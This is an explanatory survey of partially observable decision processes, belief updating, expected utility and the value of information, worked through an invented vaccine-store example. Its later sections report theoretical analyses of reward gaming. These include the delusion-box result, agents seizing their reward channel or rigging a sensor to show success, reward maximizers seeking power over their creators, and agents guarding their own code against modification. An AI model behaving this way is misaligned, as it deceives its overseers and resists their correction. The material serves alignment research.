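# How world models and latent variables link an agent's objective to the state of the world

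## Hidden states, observations and utility

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to serve an objective. People, warehouse robots and programs that trade shares are all agents in this sense. Agents rarely have direct access to the facts their objectives concern. A doctor trying to clear an infection has to judge its state from a temperature chart and a blood test. A robot may need to work out which corridor it is in from a camera image that fits several corridors equally well.

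The standard mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which came out of control theory and operations research. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) gave an early treatment. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) used the example of maintaining a machine whose internal condition the operator cannot see and whose outputs are only probabilistically related to that condition. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected this work to artificial intelligence, with a robot finding its way around an office building as its main example.

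### The decision process

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the process using a finite set $Z$ of states, a set $X$ of observations and a set $A$ of actions, over $N$ time steps. At step $t$ the world is in a state $z_t$, which the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation $x_t$, which carries some information about the state and loses or garbles the rest. The agent then chooses an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state $z_{t+1}$ that depends on the old state, the action and chance.

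"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the world reached the present one. "Partially observable" distinguishes this model from a plain Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the current state.

The transition rule, $T(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, gives the probability of each next state for each present state and action. The sensor model, $p(x \mid z)$, gives the probability of each observation in each state. Together with a starting probability for each state, $p(z_1)$, these two rules completely describe the world. An agent's world model is its own account of how states change, how its actions affect them and which observations they produce. Levine writes the world model as a pair $(p, T)$, where $p$ covers states and observations jointly.

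Authors define the sensor model in slightly different ways. Kaelbling and colleagues let the observation depend on both the action just taken and the resulting state. In Levine's version, an action can affect the observation only by changing the state, so if the agent can interfere with its own instruments, the state must include their condition.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that people also use "world model" more loosely, for video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system. The narrower sense used here is close to the one that *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) derives from the loop between agent and environment: an internal model of the hidden state, of how observations arise from it and of how actions change it.

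### The vaccine store

In an invented example, a maintenance program, the agent, looks after a clinic's refrigerated vaccine store. The store is either cold or warm. The agent has no thermometer inside, only a lamp on the outside wall that shows green or red.

The store is cold with probability 0.8. If it is cold, the lamp shows green with probability 0.95. If it is warm, the lamp still shows green with probability 0.10. Multiplying these figures gives the joint probability of each combination, which is what Levine's $p$ contains:

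| | Lamp green | Lamp red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store cold | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Store warm | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

After looking at the lamp, the agent can leave the store as it is or order a repair, which costs 10 and is certain to make the store cold. A cold store is worth 100 and a warm one 0.

Whether the store is cold or warm is a latent variable, which is a quantity in the agent's model that the agent does not observe and must infer. The hidden state is the set of values of all the latent variables at one time. Here there is only one variable, so the hidden state is "cold" or "warm". A realistic model would contain many. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what human values refer to, points out that most things in a person's picture of the world are latent variables, including trees and cars, because the eye receives light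 and the person infers the tree. More data of the same kind is not always enough to infer a latent variable's value. For example, a perfect reasoner with a video of a tree still could not work out the position of every atom in the tree.

Latent variables can stay constant over time. Levine notes that an agent unsure of how the world behaves can treat the unknown parameters of the transition rule as unobserved parts of the state and learn them along with everything else.

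### History, policy and belief

The agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far:

$$h_t = (x_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, x_t).$$

An agent that saw a red lamp, ordered a repair and then saw a green lamp has the history (red, repair, green), which does not include the temperature of the store. A trajectory, which Levine writes as $\tau$, is the complete record of a run, including the hidden states, so only someone with access to those states could write it down.

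A policy, $\pi(a \mid h)$, is a rule for choosing the next action from the history, possibly with some randomness. "Repair if the lamp is red, otherwise leave the store alone" is a policy, and so is "always repair". "Repair if the store is warm" is not one, since the agent has no way to follow it. Given a policy, the agent can use its world model to work out how probable any trajectory is. Levine writes this probability $Q_\pi(\tau)$. Taken in the order in which things happen, it is

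$$Q_\pi(\tau) = p(z_1)\; p(x_1 \mid z_1)\; \pi(a_1 \mid h_1)\; T(z_2 \mid z_1, a_1)\; p(x_2 \mid z_2) \cdots \pi(a_N \mid h_N).$$

The formula multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probability of each observation, each action and each move to a new state. Under the policy of repairing on red, the sequence warm, red, repair, cold has probability 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 × 1, or 0.18. These probabilities are the agent's expectations about where its policy will lead, and they are only as accurate as its world model.

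The agent's belief, $q_t$, is its probability distribution over hidden states, given its history. Before the agent looks at the lamp, its belief is 0.8 for cold and 0.2 for warm. It updates this belief after each observation using Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. In Levine's set-up, the world model stays fixed during these updates.

An agent has to take account of how unsure it is, so Kaelbling and colleagues rejected the simpler option of carrying forward only its best guess, "cold". Their robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Keeping track of both possibilities gives it a reason to look for a sign on the wall, instead of acting on a single guess that may be wrong about the floor. The framework treats looking for a sign like any other action, because any action can change the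 world, bring information or do both.

If an agent knows the rules of its world and computes its belief correctly, the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history. This means that no further detail about past observations or actions would improve the agent's knowledge of the current state, so the agent can discard the history and choose its actions from the belief alone. Zhu adds that in an unfamiliar environment the history can stay useful even to an agent that sees the physical state directly, because past transitions help it work out the environment's rules.

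### Utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Levine defines it on whole trajectories, $u(\tau)$, and the agent must choose the policy with the highest expected utility, the average of $u$ over trajectories weighted by $Q_\pi$. In the vaccine store, $u$ is 100 if the store is cold after the agent has acted and 0 if it is warm, minus 10 if the agent ordered a repair. This function depends on the hidden state and not on the colour of the lamp, although a designer could also define a utility function on observations alone.

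The usual justification for expected utility is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Levine states for preferences among lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. An agent behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function if its preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences are not circular, they do not reverse abruptly under small changes in probability, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion leaves the preference between the two unchanged. The theorem determines the utility function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, so values of 10 and 0 with a repair cost of 1 would describe the same agent as values of 100 and 0 with a repair cost of 10.

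Because the agent does not know the hidden state, it cannot read off the utility of its situation. It can compute an estimate, by weighting the utility of each hidden state by its belief and summing:

$$\sum_{z} q_t(z)\, u(z).$$

Here $u(z)$ is the utility of a single state, either 100 or 0. Before the agent looks at the lamp, its utility estimate is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Ordering a repair guarantees 100 but subtracts 10, leaving 90, so an agent with no lamp should order one. In general, the expected utility of leaving the store alone is 100 times the probability that it is cold, so the repair is worthwhile whenever that probability is below 0.9. The lamp is useful because a reading can move the agent's probability across 0.9.

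Each store is actually worth either 100 or 0, and the estimate of 80 is an average over the agent's uncertainty. Sometimes the agent never learns the true value. Wentworth gives the example of hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life. The hope is about that person's real circumstances, which the person hoping may never learn.

### The world, the variable and the belief

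The actual state of the world, the hidden state in the agent's model and the agent's belief about that hidden state are distinct but easy to confuse. Textbooks encourage the confusion because they generally start the agent with a correct model, so one symbol can stand for both the world's state and the model's. Levine also uses one letter for both, but adds that the world may not obey the agent's model. In Levine's example, a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address could follow its model perfectly and still leave a pizza in traffic.

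Other authors use separate symbols or terms for the environment and the agent's model of it. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) write $s_t$ for the state of the environment, which has its own rules for change and for observation. The agent has a different pair of functions, one that infers a latent representation from observations and one that predicts how that representation will evolve. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ask when the agent's pair is a good model of the environment's. Zhu writes $p$ for the underlying probabilities and $p_\theta$ for a model that an agent has learned. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats agents as predictors of their own observations. Within this theory, *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) defines a "generative process", which is the POMDP that is the real environment, and a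 "generative model", which belongs to the agent and may not yet match the environment.

In the vaccine store example, the actual state $s_t$, which this report adds to Levine's notation, is the physical condition of the store: the temperature on every shelf, the wear on the compressor, and whether the door is properly shut. The hidden state $z_t$ is a value of the agent's variable, either "cold" or "warm". The belief $q_t$ is a pair of probabilities for these values, such as 0.8 and 0.2.

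Suppose the lower shelves are at the right temperature and the top shelf is too warm. The actual state is definite, but it is unclear which of the model's two values applies until someone decides what "cold" means for a store in that condition. This ambiguity is separate from the agent's uncertainty. A belief of 0.8 means that the agent has not been able to rule out a warm store, not that the store is four-fifths cold. If the example's figures are accurate, one store in five will be warm even though the agent has made no mistake.

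### When the estimate rises

An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses actions by their effect on an estimate that it computes from its own beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledged that this looks odd, because the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answered that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of how the world changes and how observations arise, so its beliefs give the true probability of each state and its estimate gives the true expected reward. This condition is an assumption in the mathematics of planning, and it may be false for an agent working in a real clinic, which may have a wrong model of the clinic or compute its beliefs incorrectly.

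Suppose the agent's utility estimate rises from 80. A repair could be the cause, and if the store was warm beforehand, it has improved. A green lamp could also be the cause, in which case the agent has learned something about the store, which hasn't changed. Under what conditions, then, does a rise in the estimate reflect an improvement in the store?

Several links between the store and the estimate can fail. The sensor may not behave as the sensor model describes, so that green no longer goes with cold at the stated rates. The agent may make a faulty inference and form a belief that its observations do not support. The model's variable "cold" may not represent the condition that keeps vaccines usable. And the agent may replace its model with one in which nothing corresponds exactly to that variable.

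## How an observation changes beliefs and expected utility

We assume for now that the lamp behaves as the sensor model describes, the world model fits the clinic, and the agent calculates correctly. We can then use the update to calculate how much of a rise in the utility estimate comes from a change in the store and how much from new information.

### Prediction and conditioning

Engineers call the standard procedure Bayesian filtering. It has two steps, which the agent repeats for every observation. In the first, the agent predicts how the world has changed since it last looked. In Levine's notation, the predicted belief is

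$$\bar q_t(z) = \sum_{z'} T(z \mid z', a_{t-1})\, q_{t-1}(z').$$

For each state $z'$ the world may have been in, the agent multiplies its old probability of $z'$ by the probability of moving from $z'$ to $z$, then adds the results. The formula includes the last action because it affects which state the world moves to. For instance, if the agent has just ordered a repair, all of the probability moves to "cold". At the first step, the agent has no earlier belief, so it uses its starting probabilities.

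In the second step, the agent conditions on the new observation using Bayes's rule:

$$q_t(z) = \frac{p(x_t \mid z)\, \bar q_t(z)}{\bar q_t(x_t)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of the state and the observation together. The denominator is the probability that the agent assigned to the observation before it arrived, which the agent computes by summing the numerator over all the states. Dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

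In the vaccine store, the agent starts with a probability of 0.80 that the store is cold. A green lamp raises this to 0.76 / 0.78 = 0.974, and a red lamp lowers it to 0.04 / 0.22 = 0.182. The utility estimate, which is 100 times the probability of cold, moves from 80 to either 97.4 or 18.2. Red moves the belief further because it is stronger evidence. Red is 18 times as probable in a warm store as in a cold one, whereas green is 9.5 times as probable in a cold store as in a warm one.

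Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which the agent also moves. A robot is in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot knows that it is not at the goal and considers the other squares equally likely. It tries to go east, but with probability 0.1 it goes west instead, and a wall stops it at either end. The prediction step gives probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30 for the four squares. The robot then doesn't see the goal, so it rules out the third square and rescales the rest to get 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, the probability of the last square is 0.74, even though each observation alone was compatible with three squares.

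These sums are easy with two or four states. When the state is continuous, such as a temperature, they become integrals, few of which have exact solutions. *A Gaussian Sum Filter for Unifying Gaussian and Particle Filters* (2026) notes that both steps can be computed exactly if the world changes linearly, the observations depend linearly on the state and all the noise is normally distributed. For nonlinear systems, engineers generally have to approximate.

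### Predicted change and surprise

Now suppose a cold store breaks down with probability 0.1 each day, and a warm one stays warm until someone repairs it. The agent initially believes with probability 0.8 that the store is cold, leaves it alone for a day and then looks at the lamp.

Before looking, the agent predicts a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for cold, so its estimate falls from 80 to 72. The lamp is green, which raises the probability of cold to 0.684 / 0.712 = 0.961 and the estimate to 96.1. This is 16.1 higher than the day before, although the store is at best in the same condition as it was then.

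Write $U_{t-1}$ for the old estimate, $\bar U_t$ for the estimate after the prediction step and $U_t$ for the estimate after the observation. Then

$$U_t - U_{t-1} = \underbrace{(\bar U_t - U_{t-1})}_{\text{predicted change}} + \underbrace{(U_t - \bar U_t)}_{\text{surprise}}.$$

The agent computes the predicted change of −8 before it looks at the lamp, so the lamp's color doesn't affect it. With a green lamp, the surprise is +24.1. If the lamp had been red, the estimate would have ended at 12.5 and the surprise would have been −59.5.

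Surprise in this sense is measured in units of utility and can be positive or negative. (Levine uses the word for a different quantity, the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, which is large for any improbable observation, welcome or not.) Substituting Bayes's rule into the definition gives

$$U_t - \bar U_t = \sum_z \bar q_t(z)\, u(z) \left( \frac{p(x_t \mid z)}{\bar q_t(x_t)} - 1 \right).$$

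The bracket is positive for states that make the observation more probable than the agent expected overall. An observation therefore raises the estimate when it is more probable in valuable states than in poor ones.

The surprise can reflect a change in the store as well as news about conditions that already held, so the predicted change may not be the whole change in the store. A red lamp, for example, is partly evidence that the store failed overnight. To separate the change from the news, the agent has to use today's observation to revise its belief about yesterday as well, a calculation that engineers call smoothing. After a green lamp, the probability that the store was cold yesterday rises from 0.8 to 0.972, so the agent now values yesterday's store at 97.2 and today's at 96.1. The store has therefore lost 1.1 points in expectation, even though the agent's estimate has risen by 16.1.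 After a red lamp, the agent would value yesterday's store at 37.5 and today's at 12.5, so 25 points of the fall would reflect a probable breakdown and the remaining 42.5 a correction to its earlier belief.

To tell whether things have improved, an agent should therefore use its current information to estimate both how good things are today and how good they were yesterday. If it instead compares today's estimate with the one it made yesterday, it mixes changes in the world with changes in its information.

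### Why the expected surprise is zero

The agent can also ask, before it looks, how large a surprise to expect. In the original example, without breakdowns, it expects green with probability 0.78 and red with probability 0.22. Its average estimate after looking is

$$0.78 \times 97.4 + 0.22 \times 18.2 = 80,$$

which is the estimate it already has. A probable gain of 17.4 exactly balances an improbable loss of 61.8.

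The same is true for any utility function on hidden states and any sensor model. To prove it, average the new estimate over the observations, using the probabilities that the agent gives them:

$$\sum_x \bar q_t(x)\, U_t(x) = \sum_x \bar q_t(x) \sum_z \frac{p(x \mid z)\, \bar q_t(z)}{\bar q_t(x)}\, u(z) = \sum_z \bar q_t(z)\, u(z) \sum_x p(x \mid z) = \bar U_t.$$

The factor $\bar q_t(x)$ cancels, and the last sum over $x$ equals 1 because some observation must occur in each state. Statisticians call this result the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, explains that merely expecting to find evidence for a hypothesis is no reason to believe it more. An agent that expects to see a reassuring green lamp should already include most of that reassurance in its current beliefs.

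The result answers part of Kaelbling and colleagues' worry about rewarding an agent for its beliefs. If the agent updates correctly and its action is fixed, it cannot expect to raise its estimate by looking, whichever sensor it consults. Looking repeatedly and stopping at the first green lamp doesn't raise the estimate on average either, because in some runs the agent sees so many red readings first that a single green one leaves the estimate very low. The agent can raise its estimate in expectation only through the prediction step, by choosing an action that it predicts will lead to better states.

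All of this holds under the agent's own model. If the real lamp shows green more often than the sensor model allows, the surprises can average well above zero. The proof also assumes that the utility function takes hidden states as inputs and that the model accounts for any tampering with the lamp.

The agent must also expect to update properly. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes a prisoner who firmly believes that his captor is about to put a "mindworm" in his brain, which will make him conclude the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner has no reason to set his present beliefs at the average of his future ones. Skyrms's condition for treating a coming change of belief as learning is that the agent's present probability for a claim, conditional on later giving it probability p, is also p. The zero-surprise result follows from this condition alone, however the learning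 happens.

### The value of information

The agent has a reason to look at the lamp because it can then choose between leaving the store alone and ordering a repair based on what it sees. Looking does not raise the expected utility of either action on its own. The table splits the expected utilities from the original example, 80 for leaving the store alone and 90 for a repair, by the colour of the lamp.

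| | Lamp green | Lamp red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the store alone | 76.0 | 4.0 | 80.0 |
| Order a repair | 70.2 | 19.8 | 90.0 |
| Better action for that colour | 76.0 | 19.8 | 95.8 |

Each entry is the probability of the colour multiplied by the expected utility of the action given that colour. Without the lamp, the agent must choose one row, and the better row totals 90. With the lamp, it can take the larger entry in each column, leaving the store alone on green and repairing on red, for a total of 95.8. The information is worth the difference, 5.8, and the agent should give up any smaller amount of expected utility to see the lamp.

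The gain comes from avoiding unnecessary repairs. An agent that always repairs never has a warm store but pays 10 every time. The agent with the lamp repairs in 22% of cases, at an average cost of 2.2, and is left with a warm store in 2% of cases because the lamp was wrongly green. Compared with always repairing, using the lamp makes a warm store slightly more likely but raises expected utility. A thermometer that always revealed the true condition would raise it to 98.

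The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967, in a three-page note called *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence, if each probability is correct relative to the evidence behind it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof, which turns on the order of two operations. Write $u(z, a)$ for the utility of taking action $a$ in state $z$, and let

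$$w(x, a) = \sum_z \bar q_t(z)\, p(x \mid z)\, u(z, a),$$

which is an entry in the table above. Then

$$\sum_x \max_a w(x, a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_x w(x, a).$$

The left side is the value of observing before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the best entry in each column is at least as large as the entry for the action with the highest total, so the best entries sum to at least that total. The two sides are equal only if one action is best, or tied for best, whatever the agent observes.

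If a repair cost 1 instead of 10, the agent should order one even after a green lamp, since 99 is more than 97.4, and the lamp would be worthless. It would also be worthless if a repair cost 90, because the agent should then leave the store alone even after a red lamp. The lamp is useful for repair costs between about 2.6 and 81.8, and its value peaks at 13.6 when a repair costs 20, the price at which an agent without the lamp has no preference between the two actions.

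Several people anticipated Good's argument. Torsell finds a closely related one in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and L. J. Savage proved a version of the theorem in 1954. In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note written in the 1920s and published long after his death, Ramsey (1990) used calculus to show that the value of the best available action is a convex function of the agent's probability, which means its graph curves upwards. A straight line between two points on such a graph lies above the curve. Evidence can raise or lower the agent's probability, but the average of the possible new probabilities equals the present one. The expected value after looking is therefore a point on the line, and the value of acting now is the point on the curve directly below it. Kaelbling and colleagues found the same shape in problems with many steps, where the graph consists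 of flat pieces, one for each plan that is best for some range of beliefs.

The argument also works for uncertain observations. Suppose the agent glimpses the lamp in poor light and becomes 90% sure that it is green. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule averages the two possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, which gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.974 + 0.1 × 0.182 = 0.895 for cold, just low enough to justify a repair. Graves (1989) proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that free information never has negative expected value even when it is uncertain in this way.

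Skyrms spells out several conditions of Good's theorem. The agent must be sure that it will update correctly and then choose the best action. The observation must not use up money, time or anything else the agent values, and it must not change the relevant facts. Skyrms illustrates the last condition with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is, which uses it up. Similarly, opening the door in the clinic to check the vaccines could warm them.

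The theorem also depends on the theory of choice. Good assumed that an action's expected utility uses the agent's unconditional probabilities for the states. Evidential decision theory instead uses probabilities conditional on the action, so an action can look better merely because it is evidence of a good state. Skyrms uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to show that Good's theorem then fails. A player may take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the player would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. An evidential decision theorist who is offered a free look inside will presumably refuse, because after looking she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. An agent has imprecise beliefs if, for example, its probability for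 a cold store is only "somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9". Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem also fails for such agents, at least under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

For a standard utility maximizer, information has value only through the decisions it improves. Levine contrasts this with active inference, in which an agent also values information directly. The agent scores a policy partly by the mutual information between hidden state and observation, which measures how much it expects the observation to shift its belief. The lamp provides about 0.44 bits by this measure, whatever a repair costs. An active-inference agent would therefore score a policy higher for including a look at the lamp, even where a repair costs 1 and the result could not affect a sensible decision. Levine describes the direct value as a substitute that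 takes less computation than the planning required for exact utility maximization.

### Agents with limited computing power

A store described by 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion possible hidden states, and an exact update has to assign a probability to each. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller say that full belief states are intractable to compute or even represent in large problems, but report that an approximate belief can often stay fairly close to the exact one.

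One way to approximate is variational updating. The agent restricts itself to a family of simple beliefs and picks the member closest to the exact answer. A family that treats the 30 variables as independent, for example, needs only 30 probabilities, although it loses any connection between them, such as the link between a worn compressor and a warm shelf. Levine measures the fit of a candidate belief $q$ by its variational free energy:

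$$F(q, x_t) = \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{q(z)}{p(x_t \mid z)\, \bar q_t(z)} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_t) - \log \bar q_t(x_t).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of $q(z) \log \big(q(z)/q_t(z)\big)$ over all states, which is zero if $q$ equals the exact belief $q_t$ and positive otherwise. The last term does not depend on $q$, so the candidate with the lowest free energy also has the lowest divergence from the exact belief. The agent can find this candidate using the first expression, which does not contain the sum over all states in the denominator of Bayes's rule. If the family includes every possible belief, this candidate is the exact belief.

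Suppose the maintenance program can store only five probabilities for cold: 0.01, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.99. After a green lamp, the free energy (using natural logarithms) is 0.255 for 0.99, 0.502 for 0.80 and higher for the other three. The program therefore adopts 0.99, although the exact answer is 0.974. After a red lamp it adopts 0.20 instead of 0.182. It still leaves the store alone on green and repairs on red, so the approximation doesn't change its decisions. But its average estimate for an untouched store after looking is now 0.78 × 99 + 0.22 × 20 = 81.6, compared with 80 before. The zero-surprise result no longer holds, because the program can expect to raise its estimate by 1.6 just by looking. This expected gain comes entirely from the approximation, not from a fault in the lamp or the world model.

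An agent can also save effort by not computing its total utility. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes an agent that works out parts of its world model only when it needs them, which programmers call lazy evaluation, so the model can cover far more than the agent ever computes. To choose well, the agent only has to compute how utility changes with the variables that its actions influence. This is how a person can care about the happiness of someone they have never met or thought about.

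Suppose the agent's objective covers 500 stores and adds up their values. When it considers repairing one of them, the other 499 contribute the same amount whether or not it does so, and they cancel in the comparison:

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{repair}] - \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{leave}] = 90 - 80 = 10.$$

The agent can ignore the other stores here because the objective is a sum and the repair affects only one term. But if a town has two stores and needs only one of them cold, the benefit of repairing the first depends on the condition of the second. Suppose each is cold with probability 0.8, independently, and having at least one cold store is worth 100. Repairing the first store then helps only if both are warm, which has probability 0.04, so the repair has an expected benefit of 4 and costs 10. To calculate that benefit, the agent has to estimate the condition of the second store, even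 though the repair has no effect on it.

With 500 separate stores, an agent that evaluates lazily may never compute a total. It would know that repairing one store gains 10 points without having a figure for how well the other 499 are doing.

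## Objectives defined on observations and on hidden states

The agent that looks after the vaccine store has a state-based utility, a utility function whose inputs are hidden states in the agent's world model. The designer could instead have assigned the same numbers to the lamp, 100 for green and 0 for red. That would be an observation-based utility, whose inputs are the agent's observations, including any reward signals.

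If the agent can't touch the lamp, the choice between the two functions makes little difference. The agent can then make green more likely only by making the store cold, so both functions favour a repair over leaving the store alone. They favour very different actions once the agent can change what the lamp shows.

### Utility functions on observations

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act by maximizing a numerical reward that it receives from its environment, usually relies on observation-based utility. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealized agent of this kind. At each step it receives an observation $o_t$ together with a reward $r_t$. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ as

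$$V^\pi_\nu = \sum_{t} \sum_{h_t} \gamma_t\, r_t\, \nu^\pi(h_t),$$

where $\nu^\pi(h_t)$ is the probability that the policy and the environment together produce the history $h_t$, and the discount $\gamma_t$ determines how much a reward at step $t$ counts. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. It therefore averages over every environment whose probabilities a computer program can approximate from below, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer could carry out this calculation, but theorists use AIXI to work out what an ideal reward maximizer would do.

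The builders of such an agent may intend the reward to track something in the world. For example, a nurse might check the vaccines each morning and press a button that sends a 1 if they are cold. But the formula contains only $r_t$, the number that arrives at the agent's end of the channel. *Delusion Box*, an entry on LessWrong, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an early argument that AIXI would find ways to control this channel and then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do. According to Wyeth and Hutter, maximizing expected reward would arguably also lead AIXI to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose.

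An observation-based utility need not be a sum of rewards. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) allowed any function of the agent's complete sequence of perceptions. Under assumptions, one of which he thought might be implausible, he showed that the expected utility of every policy is undefined if such a function is unbounded. Researchers in this field often avoid this problem by keeping utility between 0 and 1.

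In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that a reinforcement learner built by people will alter its environment to obtain reward, whether or not this achieves what they wanted. He described an alternative without a reward channel, the observation-utility maximizer. Its designer builds in a utility function that takes the agent's history as input, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The designer may find it difficult to specify a function of histories that is high when the store is cold and low when it is warm.

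Dewey's further proposal, the value learner, does not need to know its utility function in advance. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, it has a probability distribution over utility functions, which it updates using its history. It scores a possible future history $h$ by

$$\sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h),$$

and weights this score by the probability of bringing that history about. The probabilities $P(U \mid h)$ are the ones the agent would have if that future came to pass. A value learner in the clinic might be unsure whether the staff want the store chilled or frozen, for example, and treat an instruction from a nurse as evidence.

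Active inference also places the objective on observations. In Levine's account, the agent has a goal distribution $g(x)$, which gives a high probability to the observations that the agent would like to receive. If a creature's goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37 °C, a reading well below that is surprising relative to the goal, and the creature puts on a coat. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy:

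$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[-\log g(x_t)\big] - \sum_t I_\pi(z_t; x_t).$$

The first sum is the expected surprise relative to the goal, and the second is the mutual information between hidden state and observation. Minimizing the first sum alone is the same as maximizing expected utility with $u(\tau) = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$. Levine adds that any bounded utility on observations has this form, apart from an additive constant.

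The information term gives an active-inference agent some reason to keep its lamp working. Suppose its goal distribution is 0.99 for green and 0.01 for red, and it can either leave the lamp alone or wire it to always show green. Leaving the lamp alone has an expected surprise of 1.02, less 0.30 for information (both using natural logarithms), for a score of 0.72. Wiring it provides no information but has an expected surprise of 0.01, so the agent, which chooses the lower score, wires the lamp. It would leave the lamp alone only if its goal distribution gave green a probability below about 0.80.

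### The delusion box

Many authors call this kind of behaviour wireheading, after a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) formalised it. They split the environment into an inner environment, which contains everything the designers care about, and a "delusion box" between it and the agent. The box applies a function $d$ to each observation from the inner environment before the agent receives it. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action in the inner environment and a program for the box. At first the box passes observations through unchanged.

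The agent doesn't know from the start that the box exists, but learns about it by exploring. Let $P(\mathrm{DB})$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. If the agent programs the box to output the maximum reward, it expects at least $P(\mathrm{DB}) \cdot 1$, even if it would get nothing in a world without a box. If it doesn't use the box, it expects at most $P(\mathrm{DB})\,\bar r + (1 - P(\mathrm{DB})) \cdot 1$, which generously assumes full reward in a world without a box. Using the box is certainly better once the lower bound for using it exceeds the upper bound for not using it:

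$$P(\mathrm{DB}) > P(\mathrm{DB})\,\bar r + 1 - P(\mathrm{DB}) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(\mathrm{DB}) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that expects to earn half the maximum reward without the box will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects to earn 0.9 of the maximum without the box, it will use the box by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can become this sure by exploring.

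They compared four types of agent, which differ in their utility functions and in how they weight future utility.

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation | Uses it to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged from observations, as early as possible | Uses it to produce the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal |
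| Prediction-seeking | Predicting the next observation correctly | Uses it to make observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently |

The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with each step of delay, so it may use the box even if it doubts that the box exists. If faking success takes 3 observations and reaching the goal takes 10 steps, Ring and Orseau's argument gives a probability threshold of $2^{3-10}$, or less than 1%, for using the box. The prediction-seeking agent resembles the one in a well-known objection to active inference, which Levine also describes. According to this objection, an agent that minimizes surprise without a separate goal distribution would settle in the most predictable place it could find, such as a dark, quiet room. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because observations that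 it has programmed itself can't help it rule out hypotheses about the inner environment.

The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, can use the delusion box without being deluded. It can overwrite only the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, so it can still know everything it knew before about the inner environment. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, however, have to replace what they see.

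In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They argue, for a simplified case, that an optimal reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code unchanged. The box can supply as much reward as the agent wants, so the agent only needs to protect the program that operates the box.

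Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and say that they give proofs where possible. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, comments that the arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. He accepts the problem they raise, but doesn't think the knowledge-seeking agent solves it, because its utility function is too specialized for most of the tasks people would want to give an AI system.

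### Utility computed from a learned model

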